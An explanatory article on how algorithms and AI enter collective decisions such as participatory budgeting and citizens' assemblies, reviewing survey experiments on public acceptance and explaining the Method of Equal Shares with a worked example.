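# Algorithms in collective decisions: how citizens can control how much the algorithm decides

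## What an algorithm does in a group decision, and what citizens can control

Kultur Komitee Winterthur is a group of residents who distribute cultural funding in the Swiss city of Winterthur. For the 2023/24 round, the organisers invited 300 randomly selected residents by post, and 37 accepted. On 13 April 2024 the committee met to divide about CHF 380,000 among 56 shortlisted projects, on which the members had already voted online. A display had a slider that ran from zero to the whole budget. For each position, a voting algorithm used the members' votes to work out which projects that amount would fund. The committee had to agree on one position. Money up to that amount would go to the projects the algorithm had selected, and the members would allocate the rest through discussion. Yang and Bachmann (2025) describe the meeting and the tool, which they designed with the organisers, in *Bridging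 Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*.

Cities, foundations and citizens' assemblies now use software in many collective decisions, meaning choices that bind or speak for a group and result from its members' votes, judgements or discussion. Two kinds of process are common. One is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide which projects receive part of a public or foundation budget. The practice began in Latin America in the 1980s and has since spread around the world. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three phases. First, residents propose projects and experts estimate the costs. Organisers then remove infeasible and duplicate proposals. Finally, residents vote on the remaining proposals, and a rule turns the votes into a list of projects that fits the budget.

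A citizens' assembly is a panel of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss a public question and recommend an answer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected more than 800 cases of such panels going back to 1971 (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, 2026). The Winterthur committee combines features of a citizens' assembly and a participatory budget, since its members are chosen by lot and spend money.

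Deliberation is discussion in which members give reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Aggregation combines votes as they stand into one result by a fixed procedure, the aggregation algorithm. Most of these processes use both, because each has a weakness. One Winterthur member recalled that in small groups "the stronger voices sometimes had more say". Counting votes gives shy and outspoken members equal weight but leaves out their reasons.

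### Hand counts and rules that need a computer

An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps from an input to a result, so a show of hands already uses one: count the hands for each option and take the largest number. The steps matter even when a child could carry them out. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an example with eleven voters who rank four candidates:

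- five voters rank them B, D, A, C;
- four rank them C, A, B, D;
- one ranks them A, C, B, D;
- one ranks them A, C, D, B.

The same ballots can elect A, B or C, depending on the counting rule. B wins on first places alone, with five. B also wins if each first place earns three points, each second place two and each third place one, though only by 20 points to A's 19. Instant runoff, which several countries use in political elections, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until somebody has a majority. Here it eliminates D, then A, and C beats B by six to five. A wins if the winner must beat each rival one against one.

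Flanigan and Volić chose those ballots so that the rules would disagree. In a database of about 3,000 real elections, instant runoff and the one-against-one method chose the same winner more than 99 percent of the time, while counting only first places did worst on most measures of quality. For a single office, the choice between two decent rules therefore seldom changes the winner. Rules have more room to disagree on a budget, because they must choose a list of winners with different costs.

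A city also cannot avoid the choice by finding the one correct rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy three modest conditions for every possible set of ballots: no single voter dictates the result, the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does, and the group's order of x and y depends only on how voters order those two. Somebody has to decide which condition to relax.

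A person can do all of these counts on paper, but choosing the members of an assembly is harder. Climate Assembly UK had 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, and its organisers wanted the panel to match the country on seven criteria, including age, education and views on climate. About 80 percent of people in the UK live in urban areas, so 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural ones, as Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* explains. The seats were divided the same way for each of the other criteria. Meeting all of these quotas at once is hard. A panel that mirrors the population also cannot give every volunteer the same chance of a seat, because some groups volunteer far more readily than others. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents software that keeps the chances as equal as the quotas allow.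 It computes a lottery over many panels that meet the quotas, and makes the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible. By 2021, organisers in at least five countries had used it for more than 40 assemblies, according to *Can AI make democracy fairer*, a report from Harvard's engineering school.

A newer method is the clearest example of a rule that citizens can understand but could not carry out themselves. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) defines it this way: draw the right number of volunteers at random, check whether they meet every quota, and if they do not, put them back and draw again. Any citizen can follow that, but nobody could finish it, because valid panels are so rare. Even a straightforward computer method would need about 3 × 10²⁹ steps for a fairly small case. The paper's program takes shortcuts that leave the odds unchanged, and it handled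 78 of 86 real selection problems.

Once a rule is too complex to apply by hand, observers can't check the result by redoing the calculation. They can still test some of its properties, such as whether the panel meets its quotas, which anyone with the list of members can check. But a single panel doesn't show whether every other valid panel had the same chance of being chosen, so people must trust the code on that point or demand some other demonstration.

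The second change is in who makes the small choices. A volunteer's individual chance of selection can be the same under many lotteries. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that with the older software, implementation details determine which of these lotteries the organisers get. That lottery may contain only a few panels, so that two volunteers are nearly always selected together or never are. No organiser decided on this, and most would not know it had happened.

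Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are harder for citizens to inspect or dispute than selection programs. A selection program follows a rule that its designers can write down, but a model that summarises ten thousand comments has learned from examples, and no short statement of its steps exists.

### Where algorithms enter

The OECD study is the broadest recent catalogue of AI in citizen participation. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries, collected by desk research and sorted into nine kinds of use. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, co-financed and helped conceive the study. The foundation's short version, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), gives the number of cases for each kind of use.

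| Kind of use | What the tool does | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Groups and summarises contributions | 15 | Comments on a design code in Cambridge, UK |
| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about a process | 9 | Bogotá's chatbot Chatico |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | 8 | Conference on the Future of Europe, in 24 languages |
| Facilitation | Shares out speaking time, looks for common ground | 4 | Online assembly of 514 Chileans, 2021 |
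| Simulation | Pictures the effects of a policy or event | 3 | Flood images of New York |
| Moderation | Filters spam and abuse | 3 | Social media accounts of Slovakia's president |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and back | 3 | About 2,500 spoken comments on self-driving vehicles in Lugano |
| Participation architecture | Maps opinions across a large online discussion | 3 | Finnish consultation with over 18,000 people |
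| Information development | Drafts and simplifies documents | 2 | Easy-to-read council papers in Swindon, UK |

The OECD notes in its chapter on uses, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, that its findings do not generalise beyond the cases it gathered, so these numbers cannot show how common each use is worldwide. The nine kinds cover the work around a decision, and the OECD mentions vote counting only in passing, when it discusses running elections. The Winterthur slider would fit none of the nine rows, since the algorithm behind it applies a stated rule and does not learn from data. An organiser who used the table as a checklist would therefore miss vote counting, the one stage where the algorithm's output can be the decision itself.

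Following a process from start to finish shows seven points where an algorithm can enter. The first is the choice of members, which shapes everything after it. The second is shortlisting. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 project proposals in one round and took months to cut them to 20. Zambrano and colleagues describe this phase as poorly documented in most cities, with committees deciding in person and without clear objectives. They tested whether AI could produce a rough first ranking while leaving the final decision to voters. When they asked two language models to pick the most popular projects in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, the picks were close to random, and giving the models a list of previous winners made the picks worse. Predicting each project's votes from the city's earlier rounds worked much better.

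Zambrano and colleagues could only rank projects that had already passed a human shortlist, because the rejected proposals were not available. It is unknown how the method would rank all the submitted proposals. A predictor that learns from past votes may also give low rankings to kinds of projects that nobody has yet had the chance to support, and voters cannot choose a project that is left off the ballot.

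The Winterthur organisers also used an algorithm to form discussion groups. It placed members on a flat map based on their yes-or-no votes on the projects, with people who voted alike close together, then cut the map into six wedges of six or seven people each. Members talked first within their own wedge and then in mixed groups. Of the 17 projects that won money through discussion, seven owed their place mainly to the like-minded groups and three mainly to the mixed ones. The other seven would have won on the online votes anyway. The grouping probably affected which projects won money, but it is hard to say how much, because there was only one committee and the like-minded round always came first.

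Algorithms that translate or summarise can save clerical work, but summaries are much harder to check than translations. Cambridge in the UK estimated that its sense-making tool halved the time its staff spent on residents' written comments. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, argues that researchers know far better how to judge a translation than a summary meant to reflect every opinion in a political debate. Similarly, a British government test found that Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, identified themes well but struggled to notice which ones were missing. This weakness is especially serious because residents have no easy way to find out that a summary has left out their point.

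Software can also advise people before they vote. In a 2021 experiment on Decide Madrid, the city's participation website, it suggested proposals that matched a resident's interests and summarised the comments on them. The OECD reports that this reduced information overload, although the summaries needed more work. Such advice affects which of several hundred proposals a resident reads, though it does not alter ballots. The effect of biased advice may also depend on how votes are counted. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from Aarau in Switzerland and elsewhere in which fairer voting methods reduced the effect of biased AI voting assistance.

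Most cities then count the votes with the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes received until the budget runs out. This rule is easy to explain, and a clerk can apply it by hand. Winterthur used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget that can be spent only on projects that voter supports.

Finally, an algorithm can vote on behalf of people who are absent. The OECD expects that citizens may one day own AI agents that express their preferences for them, but describes current uses of agents in participation as very limited. Zambrano and colleagues discuss a simulation in which Damle and Faltings had language models pick winning projects from a community's age, education and location data, and object that a city could use such a tool to hold a vote without asking any voters. The Bertelsmann Stiftung also lists "synthetic citizens" who replace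 real participation as an ethical risk.

### Control over the outcome and control over the extent

Most advice about these risks concerns control over the outcome. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, for example, holds that good participation will always need human oversight, accountability and a way to contest outcomes. These let people accept, change or reject what the algorithm has produced. Control over the extent comes earlier, when people decide how much of the decision to give the algorithm, if any.

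Yang and Bachmann state this second kind of control as a design aim. They suggest that other decisions could borrow the Winterthur approach, so that citizens keep control "not only over outcomes but also over the extent of algorithmic involvement". A group can have either kind of control without the other. With only a veto, it starts from the algorithm's list and has to find reasons against it, which is harder than starting without a list. A group might instead choose how much the algorithm decides but have no veto, so if it hands over half its money, it has to accept whatever the algorithm funds with that half.

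In Winterthur, choosing how much to delegate was partly mixed with choosing the outcome. The members could see the list of funded projects at every position of the slider, so they could choose a position because they liked its list. They also controlled the extent of delegation at only one stage, when they decided how much money the algorithm would allocate. The organisers had chosen to have six discussion groups, and members had no slider for the clustering software that filled them. Yang and Bachmann's summary therefore goes too far in describing "full control" over delegation. Their account is also a case study with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a committee with a slider decides differently from one without.

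In practice, control over an algorithm in a group decision comes down to four powers:

- Setting the algorithm's share, that is, the part of the budget or decision that the group leaves to it. The share can be zero.
- Seeing how the result arose, in enough detail that a member could explain it to a neighbour or spot a mistake.
- Overriding the result, which means changing it, rejecting it or having the algorithm run again on different terms.
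- Staying out as an individual. The other three belong to the group, and a majority can use them against the wishes of a minority. This one belongs to the single member who does not want an AI tool to summarise, advise or vote for her, whatever the rest have agreed.

A group can have one of these without the others, as the public lottery for assembly seats shows. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) proposes that software prepare a set of possible panels and that the organisers then choose one by a simple public lottery. Suppose there are 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, all of which meet the quotas. The organisers pick a panel by drawing one numbered ball for each digit. If they publish the list of panels beforehand, a volunteer who finds her name on 60 of them knows that she has a 6 percent chance of being selected, and she can watch the draw.

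So she can see much of how the result arises, but not how the software came up with the 1,000 panels. She has no say over how much the algorithm decides, since it composed every panel in the drum. Nobody can override the draw, which is probably right here, because anyone who could ask for another draw could keep asking until a more favorable panel came up. She can only avoid the algorithm by withdrawing as a volunteer and giving up the seat.

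## Finding out how much algorithmic involvement people accept

Some people stay out of a process by not answering the invitation, and the organiser never learns why. Organisers therefore need some idea of what people will accept before sending invitations. Published experiments show which uses of AI put people off, which arrangements people mind less, and how much the wording of a question matters. They cannot show how many of a town's residents would accept a particular tool, because nearly all the experiments asked strangers about hypothetical processes.

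### The AI penalty and who turns up

The most useful evidence on attendance comes from Germany, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025) surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos between 11 and 18 February 2025. Quotas kept the sample close to the adult population in age, gender, region and education. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected any data.

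They wrote short descriptions of 12 jobs that somebody has to do in an organised public discussion:

- Recruitment and topics: choosing a balanced set of participants, identifying what to discuss.
- Handling arguments: summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping areas of agreement, aggregating opinions.
- Moderation: checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour, judging tone and authenticity.
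- Facilitation: game-like features, translation, role-play that presents opposing views.

Each description had two versions, one in which AI did the job and one in which humans did. Every respondent read six of the 12 descriptions, drawn at random, three with AI and three with humans. After each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, such as whether they trusted the process and whether it made it hard for people like them to be heard. Because the jobs given to AI were chosen at random, a consistent gap between the two versions is an effect of mentioning AI.

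Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the job (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and perceived quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is modest compared with how much answers varied from person to person, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. Each respondent also rated both kinds of session in quick succession, which may have increased the difference.

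Respondents disliked AI most clearly for summarising, highlighting and structuring arguments, and aggregating opinions, which are the jobs researchers usually recommend it for. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking, where its weaknesses are better known. This breakdown by job was exploratory, not preregistered, and rests on about 460 ratings of each version of each job, so the order of the jobs is less certain than the overall penalty for AI.

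The penalty also depended on what people already thought of AI. The table shows how much the gap between AI-run and human-run sessions changes with each extra point on a seven-point attitude scale. A positive number means the penalty shrinks.

| Attitude | Interest in taking part | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings risks to society | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| AI can have human traits, such as humour or morals | +0.10 | +0.12 |
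| AI brings benefits to society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Own use of AI at work and at home | +0.03 | no effect |
| Technology in general helps or harms daily life | no effect | no effect |

Worry about AI's risks matters most for the penalty on interest. For someone average in every other attitude, the estimated penalty is 0.04 if their risk score is two points below the average of 4.58, and 0.56 if it is two points above. Optimism about AI's benefits matters less by itself, since even a person with the top optimism score has an estimated penalty of about 0.07. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that strong optimists prefer the AI sessions, which fits these numbers only if optimists also tend to worry less about risks, as they probably do.

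An organiser can make up for a small, even drop in interest by sending more letters, but an uneven drop changes who joins the panel. Suppose 300 invitations go out, half of them to people who are wary of AI, and 12 percent of each half would normally accept, about the rate in Winterthur. The panel would then have 18 wary members and 18 others. If mentioning AI cuts acceptance among the wary to 8 percent, the panel has 12 wary members and 18 others. Quotas on age, gender and education might not reveal the gap. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that the divide in attitudes to AI does not follow education or social background, although they did not map who holds which attitude. If this panel then sets the algorithm's share of the decision, many of the people who would have argued for zero are absent.

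Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice, because the experiment asked people to rate their interest, not to accept or decline a real invitation. One reason for caution is that income, education and young children at home made no difference to stated interest, perhaps because saying yes in a survey takes no time. An organiser can still guard against the effect with little effort. Climate Assembly UK used views on climate as one of its selection criteria, and a panel that will rely on AI could use views on AI in the same way, provided enough people who are wary of AI volunteer. The problem also appears outside Germany. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports AI penalties for political messages to citizens in the United States and the United Kingdom.

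### People alone, an algorithm alone, or both

Earlier experiments measured how people rate officials' decisions when an algorithm takes over some or all of the work. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, used the European Union's annual budget as their example. In April 2019, 572 members of a volunteer research panel read a text of about 250 words and saw a pie chart of the spending. Only the last paragraph of the text varied. It said that EU politicians had decided alone, that an algorithm had decided alone, or that politicians had decided on the basis of an algorithm's proposals.

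Respondents rated the algorithm alone lowest. On a five-point scale, it scored 0.35 lower than politicians alone for the fairness and appropriateness of the process, and 0.35 lower for acceptance of the decision, although the budget was identical. Politicians working from an algorithm's proposals did as well as politicians alone on both measures. But when asked whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it, respondents scored this mixed arrangement 0.26 lower than politicians alone, and the algorithm alone 0.49 lower.

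That last result transfers poorly to participatory budgeting. Citizens do not vote on the EU budget, so an algorithm there takes over work from representatives, whom citizens can at least vote out. In a city, a voting algorithm works on the citizens' own ballots. A safer conclusion is that people can object to a process even when they accept its outcome, so an organiser can't rely on a good list of projects to make the process acceptable.

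"Both together" can also mean very different things, and *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) distinguished two versions. Its 1,598 American participants, recruited on an online marketplace for paid tasks, each read about three decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant saw one of four arrangements for all three decisions and rated its fairness and likely accuracy from 1 to 7.

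| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes checks | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone, with no power to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred the thorough combination, largely because they expected it to be more accurate. They disliked the algorithm deciding alone for another reason, since this dislike stayed about as strong after the researchers accounted for expected accuracy. The differences in ratings were small, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of 4. Ratings were lower for policing than for the other two decisions, and the drop was especially large for human decisions.

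In the third row, participants rated an official who mostly goes along with the computer about as fair as one who does all the work. Organisers should be wary of this result. Human overseers often miss an algorithm's errors, so a person who is nominally in charge may win acceptance without protecting anybody. A survey question that asks only whether "a human should be involved" would not distinguish nominal oversight from effective oversight.

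People still prefer to keep humans involved, even after several years in which AI has become much better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing over tasks in work and daily life, found average trust of 3.41 in human workers, 3.43 in teams of humans and AI, and 3.02 in AI agents alone. Most respondents liked AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so a random sample of residents might well be more sceptical. The respondents also distinguished sharply between kinds of task, which is a reason to ask about each tool separately.

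### A small power to adjust

People accept an algorithm much more readily if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict high school students' results on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew to be wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 percent when they had to use its predictions unchanged, 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

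How much people were allowed to adjust the model hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second study with 816 people online, 47 percent chose a model they could not change, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Participants did not use all the room they had, and those allowed 10 percentiles moved the predictions by 5 on average. A third study found that people who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again, even after seeing its errors.

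*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised use of the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent. The researchers also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors. The graphs alone increased use by an amount too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. An organiser with a limited budget might conclude that letting people change the result does more for acceptance than explaining it, although explanations have other purposes, such as helping people spot mistakes.

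This carries over to a committee only in part, for two reasons. First, each forecaster chose individually, and adjusting the model affected only their own bonus. A committee adjusts by agreement or majority, so outvoted members do not get to make the adjustment they wanted. Second, a forecast has a right answer, unlike a division of cultural funding.

The finding is also easy to misuse. If letting people adjust a result by up to 2 percentiles persuades as many of them as letting them adjust it by 10, an organiser could win acceptance by giving people too little control to matter. People's willingness to use the tool doesn't show how much room a group needs to correct a bad result.

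### Why people feel they lose control

Adjustability probably works because it gives people some sense of control, and a British experiment suggests what takes that sense away. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government use of AI as delegation, in which one party hands a task to another that it cannot fully supervise. They name three ways the public can lose control: people cannot see how the system reaches its decisions, people cannot challenge those decisions, or the state becomes so dependent on the system that it cannot stop using it.

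In the experiment, 1,198 people in the UK read three short texts, on tax, welfare and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits, and the rest added a paragraph on one of the three problems to that description. The benefits-only version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of losing control by 0.36 from 4.14, on a seven-point scale.

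In the versions that mentioned a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43. Describing AI with only its benefits accounts for just 0.36 of that rise, so most of it came from the paragraph on the problem. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of respondents who read these versions wanted the state to use less AI.

A group can address each of the three problems with a power over the algorithm. Being able to see how the result arose addresses the first, and being able to override it addresses the second. The group avoids the third, dependence, if it could still set the algorithm's share to zero next year, which requires that somebody remembers how to run the process by hand. Wuttke and colleagues did not test a version in which people could inspect, challenge or withdraw the AI, so it is only a guess that these powers would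 restore the feeling of control. The experiments on adjustable forecasts make that guess reasonable.

The result also matters when an organiser asks for consent. More people will agree after reading a leaflet that lists only the benefits than after reading a balanced one, but some of them will probably change their minds when they discover the drawbacks halfway through. It is better to explain the drawbacks at the start, even if fewer people agree.

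### When the decision goes against people

People have most reason to question a process when they lose. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when it goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. The 181 participants, US residents balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, voted on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants.

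The researchers varied two things independently. About half the participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw a chart before they learned the outcome, showing the interviewees as figures positioned by a language model's prediction of their support for the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each from the low, middle and high end of predicted support, where they could read a summary and listen to extracts of the person's voice. That made four groups: 42 people had both the interview and the chart, 48 only the interview, 44 only the chart, and 47 neither.

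Everybody then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote. For those who saw the display, the researchers had picked the profiles so that average support matched that decision.

The display improved people's understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77 standard deviations and their trust in it by 0.71. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34 and their sense that their input mattered by 0.29, though the evidence for both is weaker (p = 0.06). People became more willing to accept the decision even though their support for the policies themselves barely changed. The AI interview increased people's sense of being heard by 0.51 but changed little else about how they judged the process.

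Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18, which was 0.53 less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. This ought to concern anyone running a real panel, because members who have given up several evenings are more like this group than like someone who clicked through a survey.

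The experiment's headline numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. People without the display saw only the outcome and a short justification, so the comparison shows that hearing other people's reasons works better than hearing almost nothing. A human facilitator who recorded those reasons and played them back might have achieved the same. The AI conducted interviews, made predictions and displayed information, but it did not decide, and participants in follow-up interviews wanted to keep it that way. Some had also suspected that the percentages "were not real", and the researchers had in fact arranged them. Trust rose even though the display was staged, so the rise is poor evidence that participants can tell a sound process from an unsound one.

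Several participants in those interviews did not accept a majority alone as a reason for the outcome, and one asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. An organiser could provide this with little effort.

### From surveys to a real process

Most of these respondents judged something they had never used, and experience may change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their result conflicts with an earlier study by Tessler, Bakker and others, in which people who had worked with an AI mediator were more satisfied with it than with human mediators. The findings can both be true, because the people who used the mediator had already agreed to take part, while the German sample included people who might never have done so. High satisfaction among participants therefore doesn't show how people who chose not to take part would feel. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic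 Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and Bakker, 2026) concludes that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances before it can deliver on its promise.

People can also be less open to algorithmic decisions in practice than they say they are in surveys. In a 2019 survey that Starke and Lünich cite, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a similar offer to voters in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, where an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in an earlier election but only 516 in 2022. The novelty may have worn off, and a vote against a candidate is not a vote against every use of AI, but the case does not suggest that people become more accepting of such offers with time.

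Attitudes also change quickly enough to make a survey out of date. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of the same survey and found lower acceptance in the later one, when most respondents had heard of ChatGPT. The German experiment is now nearly two years old, and the researchers thought attitudes might move either way, so organisers can't assume that the penalty is still 0.30.

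Almost all of this research is about AI, whereas a rule that funds projects from ballots is a fixed procedure that does not learn from data. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. They found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations), which varied with the label and the field and was often an artefact of study design. An organiser who calls a counting rule "AI" may therefore provoke resistance that the rule does not deserve. Calling a chatbot "a digital tool" would mislead people into consenting to something they have not understood.

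Another meta-analysis, described by the business school MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task, such as forecasting a product's sales, did not require attention to them as individuals. This suggests they would mind a computer adding up votes less than one summarising what they said in a meeting. The German respondents' dislike of AI summaries fits that guess, but they also disliked AI aggregation of opinions. A budget rule also does more than arithmetic, because it determines how much each person's wishes count. The Winterthur members rated their tool after using it, so their ratings are better evidence on this point than any survey, though there were few of them.

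You can't tell from an average how many people refuse to use an algorithm. A mean drop of 0.30 could come from everyone losing a little interest or from one person in ten losing three points, and those two situations call for different responses. In the forecasting experiments, between 24 and 32 percent of participants turned the model down, even though they could adjust it and would have earned more money by using it. In a group of 37, that would be 9 to 12 people, and a majority vote to use the tool would bind all of them.

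### What to ask the participants

The organiser should ask members anonymously and in writing before they meet, because hearing a confident neighbour praise or mock the tool will change their answers. Each question should describe the actual tool in plain words, with one benefit and one drawback. The organiser should first count how many people said zero and how many would leave, then look at the answers in between. Questions 2 and 3 are worth repeating after a practice round, since by then members will have used the tool.

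1. On the reply card, for those who decline as well as those who accept: did our plan to use an algorithm or AI affect your answer?
2. For each tool: who should do this job? The two-wave survey offers four usable answers: the computer alone, the computer with a person who checks and can step in, a person with advice from the computer, or a person alone.
3. What part of the budget would you like a fixed counting rule to allocate, and what is the largest part you could live with? Zero is a valid answer to both.
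4. If the result went against you, what would you need to see or be able to do in order to accept it?
5. Is there any tool that you do not want used on your own words or votes, or that would make you leave?

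## How the Method of Equal Shares turns votes into funded projects

Residents need to know what a counting rule would do with their votes before they can say how much of a budget it should allocate. The greedy rule and the Method of Equal Shares, which Winterthur used, can both count ballots on which voters mark the projects they support, but they often fund different projects from the same votes.

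The greedy rule goes through projects from most votes to fewest and skips any that the remaining money can't cover. It ignores which voters have already had a project funded. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which 51 percent of voters support enough projects to use up the budget and so control all of it.

### Equal shares step by step

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, proposed equal shares. The money that it divides among the voters is virtual: nobody receives any, and the accounts only limit how much of the result each voter can claim. With a budget B and n voters, every account starts at B/n. The count then runs in rounds:

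1. Set aside every project whose supporters have too little left between them to pay for it.
2. For each remaining project, find the price ρ (the Greek letter rho) at which its supporters exactly cover the cost.
3. Fund the project with the lowest price.
4. Deduct each supporter's payment from her account.
5. Start again, and stop when no project is affordable.

The price in step 2 is the lowest number that satisfies this condition:

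cost(p) = Σᵢ min(bᵢ, ρ × uᵢ(p))

Here p is the project, bᵢ is the money voter i still has, and uᵢ(p) is her utility, meaning how much she gains if the project goes ahead. Utility is zero for anyone who did not vote for the project, so only supporters pay. Each supporter pays ρ per unit of utility, or all her remaining money if she has less than that.

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't record how much each voter gains from a project, so the organisers have to assume an amount. One version sets utility equal to cost, so a voter who supports a project costing 60 counts as gaining 60 from it. If x supporters split the cost equally, ρ is 1/x, so the project with the most supporters has the lowest price and goes first, as under the greedy rule. But supporters who have run out of money no longer count, and those who can pay only part of what the others pay count as a fraction. If a project costs 25, and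 two of its supporters pay 10 while the third has only 5 left, it has 2.5 votes. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide on the rule's website, calls this total the "effective vote count", and it always equals 1/ρ. Yang and Bachmann describe the Winterthur count as starting with the projects that have the most votes, which fits this version.

### Ten voters and a budget of 100

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Votes |
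|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Voters 1 to 6 | 6 |
| B | 40 | Voters 1 to 5 | 5 |
| C | 30 | Voters 7 to 10 | 4 |
| D | 15 | Voters 1 to 4 | 4 |

The greedy rule funds A and B, which use up the whole budget. Voters 7 to 10 all agree on a project that costs only 30, and they get nothing.

Under equal shares, each voter starts with 10. All four projects are affordable at first, and A has the most votes. Its six supporters pay 10 each and have nothing left, which rules out B and D, which have no other supporters. Voters 7 to 10 still have 40 between them. They pay 7.50 each for C and keep 2.50 each. No remaining project is affordable, so the count stops with A and C funded and 10 unspent.

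C wins because nobody else can spend its supporters' money. The general form of this protection is called extended justified representation. If a group of voters all support the same set of projects, and the group's share of the budget would pay for that set, then at least one member must gain at least as much from the final result as she would have from the set. Equal shares always meets this standard when a voter's utility is the number of funded projects she supports, but it can fall short by up to one project when utility is the total cost of those projects. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes equal shares as the only known rule that meets the standard for yes-or-no ballots and can be computed in a reasonable time.

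The choice of utility can also change the winners. Flanigan and Volić present the version that counts every funded project as a gain of 1, whatever it costs. The price is then what each supporter pays, so projects with the lowest cost per supporter go first. On the same ten ballots, D wins first at 3.75 each, and C follows at 7.50. After that, the supporters of A and B can't afford them, so the most popular project loses and 55 of the 100 stays unspent. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, criticises both this assumption and the assumption that utility is proportional to cost. A very expensive project probably doesn't please a voter exactly as much as a very cheap one, but her satisfaction doesn't rise in exact proportion to cost either. An organiser who announces "equal shares" without naming the version hasn't fully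 specified how the winners are chosen.

### What to do with the money left over

Equal shares often leaves far more than a tenth of the budget unspent. In *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024) ran it on 1,274 real participatory budgeting votes, where it spent 45 percent of the budget on average. In simulations with Warsaw's ballots it spent 60 to 70 percent, according to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*, another guide on the rule's website. The main cause is voters who support only one or two projects. If none of those wins, the money in their accounts goes unspent. In a simulation with only the Warsaw ballots that supported at least eight projects, the rule spent more than 90 percent.

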